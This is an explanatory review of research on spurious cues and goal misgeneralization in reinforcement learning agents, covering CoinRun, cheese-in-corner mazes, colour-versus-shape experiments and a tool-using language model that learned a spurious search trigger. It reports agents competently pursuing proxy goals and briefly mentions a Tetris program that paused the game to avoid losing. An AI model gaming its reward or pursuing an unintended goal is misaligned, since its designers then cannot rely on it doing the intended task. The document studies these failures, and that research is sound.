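# Spurious visual cues in reinforcement learning agents and the boundary with goal misgeneralization

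## How a trained agent comes to rely on a misleading cue

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error to act in ways that collect reward. The reward is a number that the task's designer attaches to some outcome, such as touching a coin in a video game. Agents sometimes learn to respond to a feature that merely accompanied the rewarded outcome. For example, if the coin is always at the end of the level during training, the agent may learn to run to the end of the level. The end of the level is then a spurious cue, a feature that goes along with reward in training but does not cause it. The agent looks entirely successful while the cue and the reward stay together, but once they separate, it may keep running and jumping skilfully without earning any reward.

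Researchers who study image classifiers call this failure a shortcut, meaning a learned rule that relies on a spurious cue and works only while the cue keeps occurring with the reward (or the correct label). AI safety researchers tend to say that the agent has learned the wrong goal. The two descriptions may not both fit the same agent, and judging whether they do takes some knowledge of how training works.

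### What reward does to a policy

At each step the agent receives an observation, such as the pixels on the screen, and takes an action, such as a jump. The environment then changes and returns a reward, which may be zero on most steps. An episode is one run from start to finish. The agent's policy is the rule that maps its observations to actions. Here it is usually a neural network, whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers called weights. OpenAI's *Part 1*, a primer on reinforcement learning, compares a policy that chooses from a fixed set of actions to a classifier, since it takes in an observation and outputs a probability for each action.

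Most of the game-playing agents in this literature learn by proximal policy optimization (PPO), which Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, introduced. PPO is a policy-gradient method. The agent plays for a while, and the algorithm then raises the probability of actions that preceded better results than expected and lowers the probability of actions that preceded worse ones. The basic update shifts the weights in proportion to

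$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} A_i\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_i \mid s_i)$$

where $N$ is the number of steps in a batch of play and $\pi_\theta(a_i \mid s_i)$ is the probability that a network with weights $\theta$ gives to action $a_i$ in situation $s_i$. The term with the $\nabla$ is the direction in which to nudge the weights so that this action becomes more likely. The advantage, $A_i$, estimates how much better the action turned out than the policy's usual behaviour in that situation. PPO's own contribution is a brake on this process. In the version that scored best on Schulman and colleagues' simulated robots, the algorithm has no incentive to push an action's probability more than 20% away from its previous value in one round of updates.

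The advantage has to come from somewhere, and in PPO it comes from a second output. The actor chooses actions, and the critic estimates the future reward from the current situation, written $V(s)$. After each step the algorithm computes

$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

where $r_t$ is the reward just received and $\gamma$ is a discount factor slightly below 1, which makes later reward count for slightly less. The advantage is a weighted sum of these terms over a stretch of play. Suppose the agent takes one step to the right, touches no coin, and the critic's estimate rises from 6 to 7. With $\gamma = 0.999$, $\delta_t$ is 0 + 6.993 − 6, or about 0.99, and the step to the right becomes more likely although it earned nothing. This is how a reward at the end of a level comes to shape actions hundreds of steps earlier. It also means that a spurious cue has two ways in. If the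 critic's estimate rises because a wall has come into view, the actor gets credit for approaching the wall.

Both formulas include the reward only as a single number, and neither refers to a coin. The update changes every weight that helped make the chosen action probable, whether that weight responds to the coin, the wall or the colour of the sky. Over many episodes, much of this effect roughly cancels out, because features present in good and bad episodes alike are reinforced in some and weakened in others. But if a feature is present every time the reward arrives, no opposing updates cancel its reinforcement.

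### New levels that keep the old coincidence

Researchers knew that agents could memorize the levels they practised on, so they turned to procedural generation, in which an algorithm builds each level from a random seed and the supply is practically endless. Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2018), in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, built a game called CoinRun for this purpose. A character starts at the far left, a single coin lies at the far right, and the obstacles between them kill on contact. The coin is the only source of reward, and an episode ends when the character reaches the coin or dies, or after 1,000 steps. Even after training on 16,000 levels, agents did visibly better on those levels than on new ones. They did best with an unlimited supply, which gave each agent about two million different levels.

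*Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2019) introduced the Procgen benchmark, and CoinRun became the first of its 16 games. In every game, the agent sees a colour image of 64 by 64 pixels and chooses from 15 actions. In some games, agents needed as many as 10,000 training levels before they played unseen levels as well as familiar ones.

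In both papers, however, the unseen levels come from the same generator as the training levels, so the terrain is new but the coin is still at the far right. Even an agent trained on two million levels has only encountered the coin there. The variety in terrain teaches it to jump and dodge on unfamiliar ground, but does nothing to separate the coin from the end of the level. Separating them requires an out-of-distribution test, meaning one that is unlike the situations met in training. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, ran such a test by moving the coin, and their agents mostly ran past it to the end of the level.

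### Shortcuts and underspecification

The same pattern was familiar from image recognition, where Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) named it "shortcut learning" in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*. In their best-known example, if nearly all the cows in the training pictures stand on grass, a network can do well by detecting grass, and it will then miss a cow on a beach. The pictures come from *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018), which reports that a commercial classifier labelled a cow on a pasture "cow" with 0.99 confidence. For a cow on a beach, the classifier's top five labels included water and seashore but no animal.

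Beery and colleagues also measured the effect with wildlife cameras, which stay in one place and so photograph the same background repeatedly. Their classifier mislabelled 19% of animal pictures from the locations it had trained on and 41% from new ones. When they cropped each picture to the animal, the error rates fell to 8% and 20%. The rate was still more than twice as high at new locations, so the scenery outside the crop cannot fully explain the difference.

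In a toy example, Geirhos and colleagues trained a small network to tell stars from moons. Every star was in the top right or bottom left of the image, and every moon was in the top left or bottom right. At least three rules fit these images: classify by shape, by the number of white pixels (the moons are smaller), or by location. The network used location. It did very well on new images with the same arrangement, but fell to random guessing when location no longer predicted the category. Nothing in the training images favours shape over location, even though a person would call shape the right answer.

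A learner can come to rely on a spurious cue for two different reasons, and the coin is an example of only one. A recent formal definition in *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026) captures the other. It splits the input into a core part and a spurious part. In training, the spurious part carries information about the target beyond what the core part carries, and after deployment it carries none. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) describes a medical case that fits this definition well. A skin-cancer classifier relied on the ink that doctors draw around suspicious lesions. The ink reflected the doctors' judgment, which may have used facts that no photograph contains, so the most accurate predictor on the training data had to use it. D'Amour and colleagues call this a structural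 failure, because accuracy in training conflicts with the rule the designer wants.

With the coin there is no such conflict. Once an agent has located the coin, the wall adds nothing to its knowledge of where the reward is. A policy that tracks the coin and ignores the wall would earn full reward in training, and so would one that tracks the wall and ignores the coin. D'Amour and colleagues call this second situation underspecification, meaning that several rules fit the training data equally well, so the data do not determine which one is learned. A training procedure sensitive only to training performance will then return an arbitrary one of these equally good rules. In their experiments, training runs that differed only in the random seed, the number that fixes the chance elements of training, produced predictors with different shortcuts.

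"Arbitrary" here means that the data alone do not determine which rule the learner picks up, though other factors may still determine it quite reliably. Geirhos and colleagues list the network's architecture, the training data, the loss function and the optimization method, which together make up the learner's inductive bias, the set of assumptions that makes some rules easier to learn than others. The star-and-moon network could use position as a shortcut because nothing in its design made it disregard position. A convolutional network could not have taken that shortcut, because it applies the same pattern detectors all over the image. For reinforcement learning, Langosco and colleagues expect the substitutes for the rewarded goal to be easier to learn than the goal itself, because they use simpler features or provide feedback more often. Their agents misbehaved in the same way across several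 random seeds. Since the training reward never favoured the wrong rule, this consistency is more naturally explained by an underspecified task and a strong bias in the learner than by a structural failure.

### A thousand levels with the coin at the wall

Suppose the coin always touches the right-hand wall in 1,000 training levels, and reaching the coin gives a reward of 10, as in Procgen. A policy that follows the rule "go to the coin" collects 10 in every level, or 10,000 in total. A policy that follows the rule "go right" also collects 10,000, because it touches the coin when it reaches the wall. If both policies take the same route, their actions and rewards are identical at every step, and so are the returns from which the critic learns.

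The two totals are equal, so training does not favor either rule, even with a million levels of the same kind. "Go to the end wall" would also get the same total, although going to the wall is a different behavior from going right.

If the coin is moved elsewhere in 20 of the 1,000 levels, and an agent running right bumps into it by accident in half of those 20, "go to the coin" still collects 10,000 while "go right" collects 9,900. Training can now favor going to the coin, but the difference is 1% of the total, and how small a difference is enough in practice is an empirical question.

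The reward function is correct throughout, since it rewards touching the coin, which is exactly what the designer wants. This differs from specification gaming, in which an agent exploits a badly chosen reward. Geirhos and colleagues mention a program that was supposed to learn Tetris and learned to pause the game so that it would never lose. Correcting the reward would help with the Tetris program, but not with the coin agent. Shah, Krakovna and colleagues (2022) stress in *How undesired goals can arise with correct rewards* that an agent can learn to pursue the wrong thing even when the reward is right.

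### From labelling to moving

Spurious cues also affect agents built on language models. In *Spurious Tool Use*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a language model that could search the web or run Python code. The 1,000 training questions were split evenly between factual ones, which benefited from search, and mathematical ones, which benefited from code. In one run, they put an irrelevant tag, made to look like a label from a web index, in front of every factual question. When they later put the same tag in front of school mathematics problems, the model's rate of web searches on them rose from 0.9% to 40.1%. The reward depended only on the final answer, so a needless search did not lower it if the model ignored the results.

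That result is a shortcut in a policy, and few people would call the tag a goal, because it sets off a search and the model does nothing to obtain more tags. The CoinRun agent is harder to classify. Each of its moves changes the next observation and brings the end of the level nearer, and it arrives at the same kind of place across levels with different pits and enemies. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, found a related regularity in maze agents. They trained agents to reach particular objects, then offered them pairs of objects in combinations that training had not covered. In about 90% of the held-out pairs, a single score per object correctly predicted which of the two an agent would reach more often, although nothing in training had required the agents' choices to be that orderly.

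In goal misgeneralization, an agent in a new situation stays competent but acts toward something other than the intended objective, which is whatever the training reward is given for. In a capability failure, it stops acting competently toward anything. Langosco and colleagues point out that this distinction is difficult to make for classifiers. If a network answers "seashore" to a picture of a cow, it has made a mistake, but it makes little sense to ask whether it was skilfully pursuing something else. It makes more sense to ask this about an agent that clears every obstacle and runs past the coin.

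Geirhos and colleagues adapt Morgan's Canon, a rule from animal psychology, to advise against crediting a network with a high-level ability when a shortcut adequately explains its behaviour. On that view, the CoinRun agent may be no more than a classifier that labels each screen "right". The opposing view is that a policy that reliably steers around obstacles to the end of the level has acquired a proxy objective, which matches the intended objective in training but differs from it elsewhere.

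## Agents that run to the end of the level or the corner of the maze

The case for calling "go right" a goal depends partly on what exactly the CoinRun agent learned, and the first evidence on this came from moving things around in its levels. Langosco and colleagues presented their 2022 experiments as the first explicit empirical demonstrations of goal misgeneralization. Two of them concern position: a coin that always stands at the end of a level, and a piece of cheese that always lies in the corner of a maze. (In the others, an agent had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line, or collected more keys than it could use.)

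### The coin away from the wall

Langosco and colleagues trained agents under the standard rules of CoinRun, where the coin is always beside the right-hand wall and touching it earns a reward of 10. They trained each agent with PPO on 100,000 levels for 200 million steps, which took about 30 hours on one graphics processor. The network received one frame at a time and had no memory of earlier ones.

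For the test, Langosco and colleagues changed only the coin's position, placing it at random somewhere the agent could reach. The agent generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level, still dodging enemies and getting past obstacles. Because the agent kept these skills, they call this a failure of the goal rather than of capability.

The episode continues if the agent reaches the end of the level without the coin. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, retrained the agent on the same number of levels for the same number of steps, and they show an episode in which it jumps up and down against the right-hand wall while the coin is on the screen behind it. Lack of memory could explain why an agent doesn't return to a coin that has left the screen, but it doesn't explain this episode, because the coin is in full view.

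### Coins collected by accident

A coin in the middle of a level often lies in the agent's path, so even an agent that ignores coins will pick up many. Armstrong and colleagues tested their agent on 50,000 levels with randomly placed coins, and it got the coin in 59.13% of them. They compared it with a crude policy that switches at random between moving right, jumping right and moving down to the right, which got the coin 55.50% of the time. Without that comparison, the agent could be mistaken for a mediocre coin-seeker.

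With so many levels, a gap of 3.63 points is too large to be chance. But the random mover also runs into monsters and gets stuck, so a trained agent would do better even if it never responded to a coin. Armstrong and colleagues, some of whom work for a company that was promoting its own remedy for the problem, think this plausibly explains the whole gap.

In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), Shah, Varma and colleagues at DeepMind replicated the experiment with a different learning algorithm, V-MPO, and a network with a memory component. They had about 100 million levels available for training, a thousand times as many as Langosco and colleagues used. They trained with 10 random seeds, kept the best-scoring version of the network from each run, and evaluated it on 1,000 episodes. When the coin was fixed at the end in training and moved to the middle in the test, these agents also ran to the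 end and typically ignored the coin. Neither memory nor many more levels prevented the failure. For a cleaner comparison, the team kept the same agents and made the coin invisible. The average reward hardly changed, which suggests that the agents had been touching coins only because they were in the way.

Langosco and colleagues had also used an invisible coin, and their result points slightly the other way. They estimated how often a policy that could not see the coin would miss it and run on to the end. Their agents did so less often, including those trained only with the coin at the wall. Taken literally, this result means that the coin attracted the agents to some extent.

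However, their failure rate counts only episodes in which the agent reaches the end without getting the coin. If a coin in an odd place made the agent die or get stuck more often, the rate would also fall, without the agent pursuing the coin more often. The DeepMind measure, average reward, goes up only when the agent touches the coin. The two teams also used different algorithms, networks and rules for placing the coin, so both results may be correct for the agents they tested.

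The 59% from Armstrong and colleagues does not settle the matter because the two papers use different baselines, as one of the earlier paper's authors confirmed to Armstrong's team. In all three studies, though, the agent mostly ran past coins it did not hit by chance.

### Moving right or reaching the wall

Moving the coin shows that the agent is not heading for it, but leaves open whether the agent is trying to reach the wall at the end of the level or simply moving right, since both lead to the wall in an ordinary level. Langosco and colleagues tried to tell the two apart by examining the critic and then the actor.

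To test the critic, they collected 950 images from different stages of CoinRun levels, with and without a coin in view, and recorded the critic's estimate of future reward for each. The estimate was much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference at any stage. They also mapped how strongly the estimate would respond to a small change in each pixel, and the end wall stood out at least as much as the coin. They treat these maps with some caution because deadly buzzsaws occasionally seemed to raise the estimate. The maps also don't rule out a small effect from the coin.

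A high estimate at the wall is unsurprising, since in training an agent standing there was always about to receive a reward of 10. Distance to the coin explains only part of the rise in the estimate along the level. With the discount factor of 0.999 that Langosco and colleagues used, an agent certain to reach a coin 100 steps away should get an estimate of about 9.05 (10 × 0.999¹⁰⁰). Much of the remaining rise presumably comes from the agent having already survived the level's dangers, and a tall wall that appears only at the end is a good sign that they are over.

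To test the actor, Langosco and colleagues let the agent walk through the end wall. The agent reached the wall 114 times, and each time it went through and kept moving right. In a typical episode, the critic's estimate peaked around step 35, when the agent was just to the left of the wall, but the agent kept going.

An agent trying to move right and one trying to reach the wall would behave the same way until they touched it. After that, an agent trying to reach the wall should stay beside it or come back after overshooting, but this agent always passed through, as expected if it were simply moving right. Langosco and colleagues conclude that the actor learned a directional proxy, "move right", while the critic learned a location proxy, the wall.

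The 114 out of 114 result with the permeable wall is strong evidence against the goal "stay at the wall", but only weak evidence against a goal like "touch the wall once". In training, reaching the wall meant touching the coin, which ended the episode, so no update ever taught the actor what to do after arriving. An actor that had learned to touch the wall once would have no trained behaviour for the moment afterwards, and might well keep moving in the same direction.

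A later CoinRun study, *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, gives a little evidence about how the actor behaves at an ordinary, solid wall. Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) trained a PPO agent in the usual way, then let it hand control to a better-trained agent whenever it was uncertain which action to take. They ran each version of this setup on 1,000 test environments. The agent asked for help most often at the far right wall and rarely when it met a coin in the middle of the level. This is roughly what one would expect from a policy whose main rule is to go right. Its action probabilities stay firm as it passes the coin and become uncertain at the wall, where going right no longer works and where, in training, the episode would already have ended.

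### How the actor and the critic came apart

The actor and the critic are separate outputs of one network and share the layers that process the image, so the same visual features are available to both. Langosco and colleagues attribute the mismatch to different inductive biases, which may be explained by what each output has to produce.

At nearly every point in a CoinRun level, a good action includes moving right, so the actor can learn "right" almost as a constant and use the image mainly to time its jumps. The critic can't rely on a constant, because its output has to be low in some places and high in others. It needs something on the screen that marks how close the reward is, and the wall is a large, reliable marker.

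Training did not force the actor and the critic to agree. In PPO, the critic's estimates affect the updates, but the actor does not use them to choose actions. While the wall was solid, an actor that kept going right always reached the place the critic rated highest, so the updates did not correct the mismatch. Langosco and colleagues call the actor's rule a "non-robust proxy of a non-robust proxy". They add that such a mismatch could cause goal misgeneralization even if the critic had learned the true value of every situation.

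The critic can therefore mislead anyone who looks inside an agent to find out what it is pursuing. It seems the natural place to look because it assigns a value to every situation, but in this agent those values would have led to a wrong prediction about where the agent would go once the wall was open.

### The cheese in the corner

The maze experiment is harder to dismiss than "move right", a habit so simple that a sceptic may not want to call it navigation. The experiment implements an idea from Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, and uses Procgen's Maze game, in which a mouse has to find a piece of cheese. Kruskal's algorithm builds each maze by joining cells without closing a loop, so there is exactly one route between any two points.

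In the original game, the cheese lies in a random spot. Langosco and colleagues always put it in the upper right corner during training, then placed it randomly again for the test. The agent ignored the cheese and went to that corner.

Only one route leads to that corner, and it may run left or down for long stretches, so a fixed preference for "up" and "right" would soon leave the mouse stuck in a dead end. To reach the corner in new mazes, the agent has to respond to the layout of the walls, which means it learned something about a place and not merely a direction.

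Langosco and colleagues then trained separate agents with the cheese placed at random within a region in the upper right of the maze, varying the region's size from 1 to 16. At size 1 the cheese is always in the corner, but at larger sizes the corner is only a rough guide, and a mouse that goes there and stops will miss some of the rewards. Agents trained with larger regions did better in fully random mazes. However, they kept using location as a proxy until the region was quite large, which the researchers found somewhat surprising.

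This is a little less surprising if the agents had a rule between "go to the corner" and "go to the cheese", perhaps "go to the upper right part of the maze, then look for cheese nearby". That rule finds the cheese in every training maze, whatever the size of the region, even though going to the corner no longer does. With a discount factor of 0.999, a ten-step detour also reduces the reward by only about 1%. Only cheese on the far side of the maze would reveal the rule, and no training maze had cheese there until the region had grown large. Langosco and colleagues did not test for this rule, but it would explain why the agents kept going to the corner after the cheese was no longer always there.

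### How many exceptions are enough

Langosco and colleagues trained a series of CoinRun agents, varying the share of training levels in which the coin was placed randomly instead of at the end. Failures dropped sharply when just 2% of the levels had randomly placed coins, and larger shares reduced them further.

The agent that Armstrong and colleagues trained missed the coin in about 41% of levels where the coin was placed randomly. At that rate, ignoring the coin would lose about 0.8% of the total reward, which is about as small as the loss in the example of the thousand levels. This estimate is probably too high, because in some of those levels the agent missed the coin by dying where a coin-seeking agent would have died too.

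Such a small loss may have had a large effect because episodes in which the agent misses the coin can last much longer than others. A typical run reaches the wall in about 35 steps. An agent that has missed the coin can stay at the wall until the 1,000-step limit, so one such episode contributes as many steps as almost 30 ordinary ones. At each of those steps, the critic predicts a reward that never comes. Its value estimate for a wall without a coin should then fall, so the actor would no longer be reinforced for going there.

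Shah and colleagues instead broke the link by spreading the coin over a stretch at the right-hand end of the level during training, and they placed coins randomly across whole levels only in the test. An agent trained with coins in the last 20% of the level went on to collect coins anywhere. The team placed coins at intervals of 10% of the level's length, so the last 20% contains three positions (80%, 90% and 100%), and the coin was away from the end in about two-thirds of the training levels. Langosco and colleagues moved the coin away from the end in only a small share of levels, but in those levels it could be anywhere.

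In videos on the team's companion website, also called *Goal Misgeneralization*, the agent trained with a fixed coin runs to the end of the level and earns nothing before time runs out, while the other agent collects its coin wherever it is. Both dodge monsters and obstacles competently.

The second agent's behavior is consistent with having learned either "get the coin" or a weaker rule, "go right, and take the coin when it comes into view". In CoinRun the agent starts at the far left and every coin lies to its right, so the weaker rule eventually reaches every coin. In a maze, cheese in the lower left may be far from the route to the upper right corner, so a similar rule could miss it. This may be why exceptions close to the usual place were enough to correct the CoinRun agent, while the maze agents needed exceptions across a large region. A test that started the agent to the right of the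 coin could distinguish the two rules.

### The maze experiment in 2025 and 2026

The most direct follow-up is *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025). It uses new grid mazes in which the cheese usually lies in the top left corner, and measures how often the cheese must lie elsewhere for the agent to learn to seek it instead of the corner. The paper first proves that rare exceptions may not be enough.

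Let $\alpha$ be the share of training levels in which going to the corner is a poor way to get the cheese, and let the return on each level lie between 0 and 1. A policy that always goes to the corner loses at most 1 on those levels and nothing on the others, so its average falls short of the best possible by at most $\alpha$. Real training does not find the exact optimum. Suppose it ends with some policy whose average is within $\varepsilon$ of the best. If

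$$\alpha \le \varepsilon,$$

the policy that always goes to the corner is good enough to be the one that training ends with. The proof shows only that this can happen. Whether it does depends on the biases of the learner, which the theorem leaves out.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues trained agents with PPO and a network modelled on that of Langosco and colleagues. They drew levels from a fixed mixture and varied the share in which the cheese was not in the corner from 0.001% to 10%. The agents kept going to the corner until that share reached about 10%. At lower shares, they did well when the cheese was in the corner and still reached the corner reliably when it was elsewhere, so they could still navigate the maze.

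This figure is five times the 2% that was enough in CoinRun, and the real gap may be wider, because Langosco and colleagues tested no share between 0 and 2%. Lost reward does not explain the difference. A mouse heading for the corner crosses only a small part of the maze, so it probably reaches cheese placed elsewhere less often than the CoinRun agent reaches a coin placed before the end of the level. An agent that follows the shortcut should therefore lose more reward per exception in the maze than in CoinRun, yet the maze agents needed more exceptions.

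A second task from the same study suggests that the kind of cue matters. In this task, the cheese usually sits on a dish, which can be anywhere in the maze. Separating the cheese from the dish in about 1% of levels was enough to prevent the failure. One possible reason is that an agent trained on dishes already has to locate an object and find a route to it, so it only has to switch objects, while an agent trained on the corner has never needed to locate anything. Two tasks are weak evidence for a general rule, but this comparison holds the algorithm and the type of network fixed, unlike a comparison between CoinRun and the maze.

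Abdel Sadek and colleagues also looked at where in a maze the failure occurs. They kept the walls and starting square fixed, moved the cheese through 122 positions, and mapped how well each trained agent did. Agents trained with a larger share of exceptions reached the cheese in a larger part of the maze. Those trained with an intermediate share reached it in some positions but not in others. The maps show only one training run for each setting, but they make it hard to describe these intermediate agents as having either the right goal or the wrong one. The maps also fit the idea that the agents with mid-sized regions in the earlier maze experiment had learned something in between.

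Work from 2026 has added less on position. Brown and Young's mazes vary the colour and shape of the target. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026), a thesis, does include a case study with a goal in the corner, set in DistShift, a small grid world with patches of lava. In training, the goal is always in the top right corner and the lava never moves, but the test changes both. The policy is a decision tree, a chain of simple checks on the squares around the agent, so a person can see the misgeneralization by reading the tree, without designing special test levels as Langosco and colleagues did. After retraining on levels with randomly placed goals and lava, the new tree solved them and was still readable.

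## Colour, shape and training history: which feature an agent follows

The misleading cue in CoinRun and the cheese maze was a place or a direction, but the rewarded object's colour and shape also go together in training. Langosco and colleagues separated these two features in a second version of the maze. In training, the agent earned its reward by touching a yellow diagonal line in a random spot, so it could succeed equally well by looking for something yellow or for a line. Each test maze instead contained a red line, which matched the old target only in shape, and a yellow gem, which matched it only in colour.

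The agent went to the yellow gem 89% of the time (n = 102), excluding cases where the only route to the gem ran through the red line. This is misgeneralization if the designer wanted the agent to collect lines, but correct behaviour if the goal was to collect yellow objects.

In later experiments, whether an agent followed colour or shape depended on how the game drew the objects, what the agent had learned earlier, and sometimes chance. This makes it hard to conclude that these agents respond to colour more than shape.

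### Lines that vanished

*Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (Ramanauskas and Şimşek, 2023) reports that the original code draws each frame at 512 by 512 pixels and shrinks it to 64 by 64 for the agent. In the largest mazes, 25 squares across, each square ends up two or three pixels wide. In a sample of 100 levels, the line disappeared completely about half the time and the gem about a fifth of the time. When they remained visible, they were one to four coloured pixels, too few to show much shape. The gem was also a slightly different yellow from the training line, and the red line had a few yellow pixels on it.

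An agent with no preference would reach the gem in 65% of levels if it went to whichever object it could see and reached each equally often when it saw both or neither. This rough estimate assumes that the two objects vanish independently, so the agent sees only the gem in 40% of levels, only the line in 10%, both in 40% and neither in 10%. The vanishing lines could therefore account for a good part of the 89%, but probably not all of it.

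Ramanauskas and Şimşek rebuilt the test to remove these differences. They used mazes of 5 by 5 squares, redrew the objects in pure colours, and made both shapes visible to the agent. They also removed dead ends, so an agent could always reach one object without crossing the other. A training run now took about 40 minutes on a graphics processor instead of 40 hours. They trained more than 1,000 agents and tested them on more than 10 million episodes.

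In such small mazes, an agent often steps on one object on its way to the other. When a yellow line was paired with an invisible object, the agent stepped on the invisible object first, by chance, about 20% of the time. An agent that heads for only one of two objects will therefore reach it first in about 80% of levels, so 80% was treated as a full preference. Competence was measured separately, by episode length. A trained agent needed about 4 steps to reach an object, and an agent moving at random needed 96.

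### One colour, two channels

The first 100 agents were trained to reach a yellow line in mazes with textured backgrounds and differed only in their random seed. Most strongly preferred a yellow gem to a red line, as in the original experiment. A few had no preference but still moved about competently.

The pattern changed when the test line was green. Many agents chose it over the yellow gem, while others still went to the gem. This is odd if agents simply rank colour above shape, since green is no closer to yellow than red is.

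Ramanauskas and Şimşek trace an agent's apparent preference for colour or shape to the way a computer stores colour. The agent receives each image as three grids of numbers, the red, green and blue channels. Pure yellow is full strength in red and green and zero in blue, so an agent can find a yellow line through the red channel, the green channel or both, and all of these work perfectly in training. On a black background, an agent that relies on the red channel cannot see a green line but can see a yellow gem, so it goes to the gem. An agent that relies on the green channel sees both objects. One agent appears to prefer colour and the other shape, but they may differ only in the channel they happened to learn from.

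The background textures complicated this because they were not equally bright in all three colour channels. When Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained another 100 agents on plain black backgrounds, the results for red and green lines were much more similar. When the agents could choose between a red line and a green line, they split roughly evenly, and many had no strong preference.

An agent that relies on green should choose a green line over a red one, and the yellow gem over a red line, because yellow contains green and red does not. Across the 100 agents, the first preference predicted the second with an R² of 0.56, meaning that it accounted for 56% of the variation between agents. The researchers had expected a stronger relationship. One agent preferred the green line to the red line and the red line to the yellow gem, as if it had learned to prefer both a shape and a colour.

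Colour channels can't fully explain the agents' choices, even in the cases that prompted the idea. A green line and a yellow gem are equally bright in the green channel, so an agent that responded only to that brightness would not prefer the line. The many agents that chose the line must also have responded to its shape or responded negatively to the red in the gem.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 100 agents to reach a red line on a black background, where only one channel shows the line, and expected no misgeneralization. But when the agents had to choose between a yellow line and a red gem, roughly half pursued each, which the researchers say they can't explain. A possible clue is that agents trained on red lines chose them over blue or green lines in more than 80% of levels. This is above the ceiling set by chance contact with the other line, so the agents seemed to be avoiding that line,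 perhaps because it looked like a wall. Since yellow contains green, the same avoidance might have kept some agents away from the yellow line, but nobody has tested this.

### When only the seed differs

In these experiments, the seed set the network's starting weights and the levels it trained on. Agents with different seeds differed in which object they approached, even though they had the same reward, kind of levels and training procedure, and most became equally competent. Langosco and colleagues had found the same behaviour in every seed they tried, but they used a red line and a yellow gem, a pair for which most agents make the same choice.

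To look for rarer behaviour, Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 512 agents to reach a white line, which is visible in all three colour channels, and tested each on 11 pairs of objects. Only one agent strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line and remained highly capable. Another did worse than random movement when both lines were pure red, green or blue, but strongly preferred purple lines. In a separate group trained on a red line, one agent competently pursued a blue line when the alternative was green, although it had never been rewarded for reaching a blue line.

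Each agent played 1,000 levels for each pair, so a strong preference is unlikely to be a measurement error. But anyone who searches 512 agents for oddities will find some, and Ramanauskas and Şimşek dismiss one apparently circular preference as almost certainly a statistical artefact. Their search does show that a study with five or ten seeds would usually miss a behaviour that occurs once in 500.

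Seeds have a similar effect on image classifiers. Ritter, Barrett and Santoro (2017), in *Cognitive Psychology for Deep Neural Networks*, found that networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, grouped objects by shape more than by colour. The strength of this bias fluctuated during training and varied greatly between networks that differed only in their seed, even though those networks classified almost equally well.

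### Crosses, rings and diamonds

The agents that Brown and Young trained in 2026 mostly followed shape. Each maze was 8 by 8 squares and contained a coloured symbol drawn on a 16-by-16-pixel square. An agent got a reward of 1 for reaching its target and lost 0.1 for each step that did not reach it, and an episode ended after 200 steps if the agent was still searching. The 12 targets were a cross, a plus, a diamond and a ring, each in black, red and blue.

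Brown and Young trained one agent on each of the 12 objects, then trained copies of each agent in a second stage, each copy on one of the eight red or black objects. They left blue objects out of the second stage because red and blue each occupy one colour channel, so results for blue should mirror those for red. This produced 108 agents. Another 190 agents trained with a distractor, an extra object that had no effect on the reward, in at least one stage, bringing the total to 298.

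In the tests, the agents faced pairs drawn from 24 objects, which included a colour and two shapes that had never been part of a target. There are 276 such pairs, and each agent played 100 mazes with every pair while Brown and Young recorded which object it reached first. They then gave each object a score for each agent, in the same way that chess federations rate players. The probability of choosing object A over object B depends only on the difference between their scores:

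$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\text{score}_A - \text{score}_B)}}$$

Scores fitted to three-quarters of the pairs correctly predicted the favourite in 89.73% of the rest, excluding near-ties. Such orderly choices may not show that an agent has a goal, but they let us compare how strongly agents favour different features by averaging the scores of all the objects that share each feature.

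On average, agents were drawn more to shapes than to colours. The cross attracted them most and black least, perhaps because the maze walls are also black. Some agents departed from this average. One trained on a red diamond strongly preferred red things and was only weakly drawn to diamonds, whereas one trained on a red cross strongly preferred crosses to red things. Agents ignored most of the objects they met, but those trained on a greater variety of features pursued more objects.

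Agents continued to favour features of targets from earlier training. An agent that learned to reach a blue diamond and then a red cross still favoured blue objects and diamonds after the second stage. Across the agents trained in two stages, features of the first target scored much higher than in otherwise similar agents that had never trained on them.

The effect was less intuitive when the two targets shared a feature. An agent that first learned to reach a red object of another shape and then a red cross became more attracted to red, but its attraction to crosses stayed much weaker than that of an agent trained only on the red cross. Training seemed to assign the shared feature credit that would otherwise have gone to the new one. Reversing the two stages could therefore change an agent's final preferences considerably, whereas it made little difference when the targets had nothing in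 common.

Each agent had a single seed, which is a weakness given how much seeds mattered in Ramanauskas and Şimşek's experiments. Any one agent's preferences might change in a rerun. The averages over many agents are more reliable, because chance differences between runs should roughly cancel out.

### Why one maze favours colour and the other shape

Brown and Young attribute their agents' tendency to follow shape to the agents' convolutional networks. They cite Ritter and colleagues, and also Feinman and Lake (2018). *Learning Inductive Biases with Simple Neural Networks*, the latter paper, found that a small convolutional network's choices depended clearly on shape and much more weakly on colour. But unlike Brown and Young's agents, which started from random weights, those networks had already learned to sort objects into categories, where shape is often the best guide, so their bias may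 have come from their training data.

Other networks of the same type favour texture over shape. *Are Deep Neural Networks Adequate Behavioural Models of Human Visual Perception?* (2023) describes tests on pictures that combine the outline of one object with the surface of another, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. People nearly always identified the object by its outline. Networks trained on ImageNet had a texture bias of 57.1% to 82.8%, depending on their design. Texture isn't the same as colour, but the result makes it hard to argue that convolution by itself favours shape.

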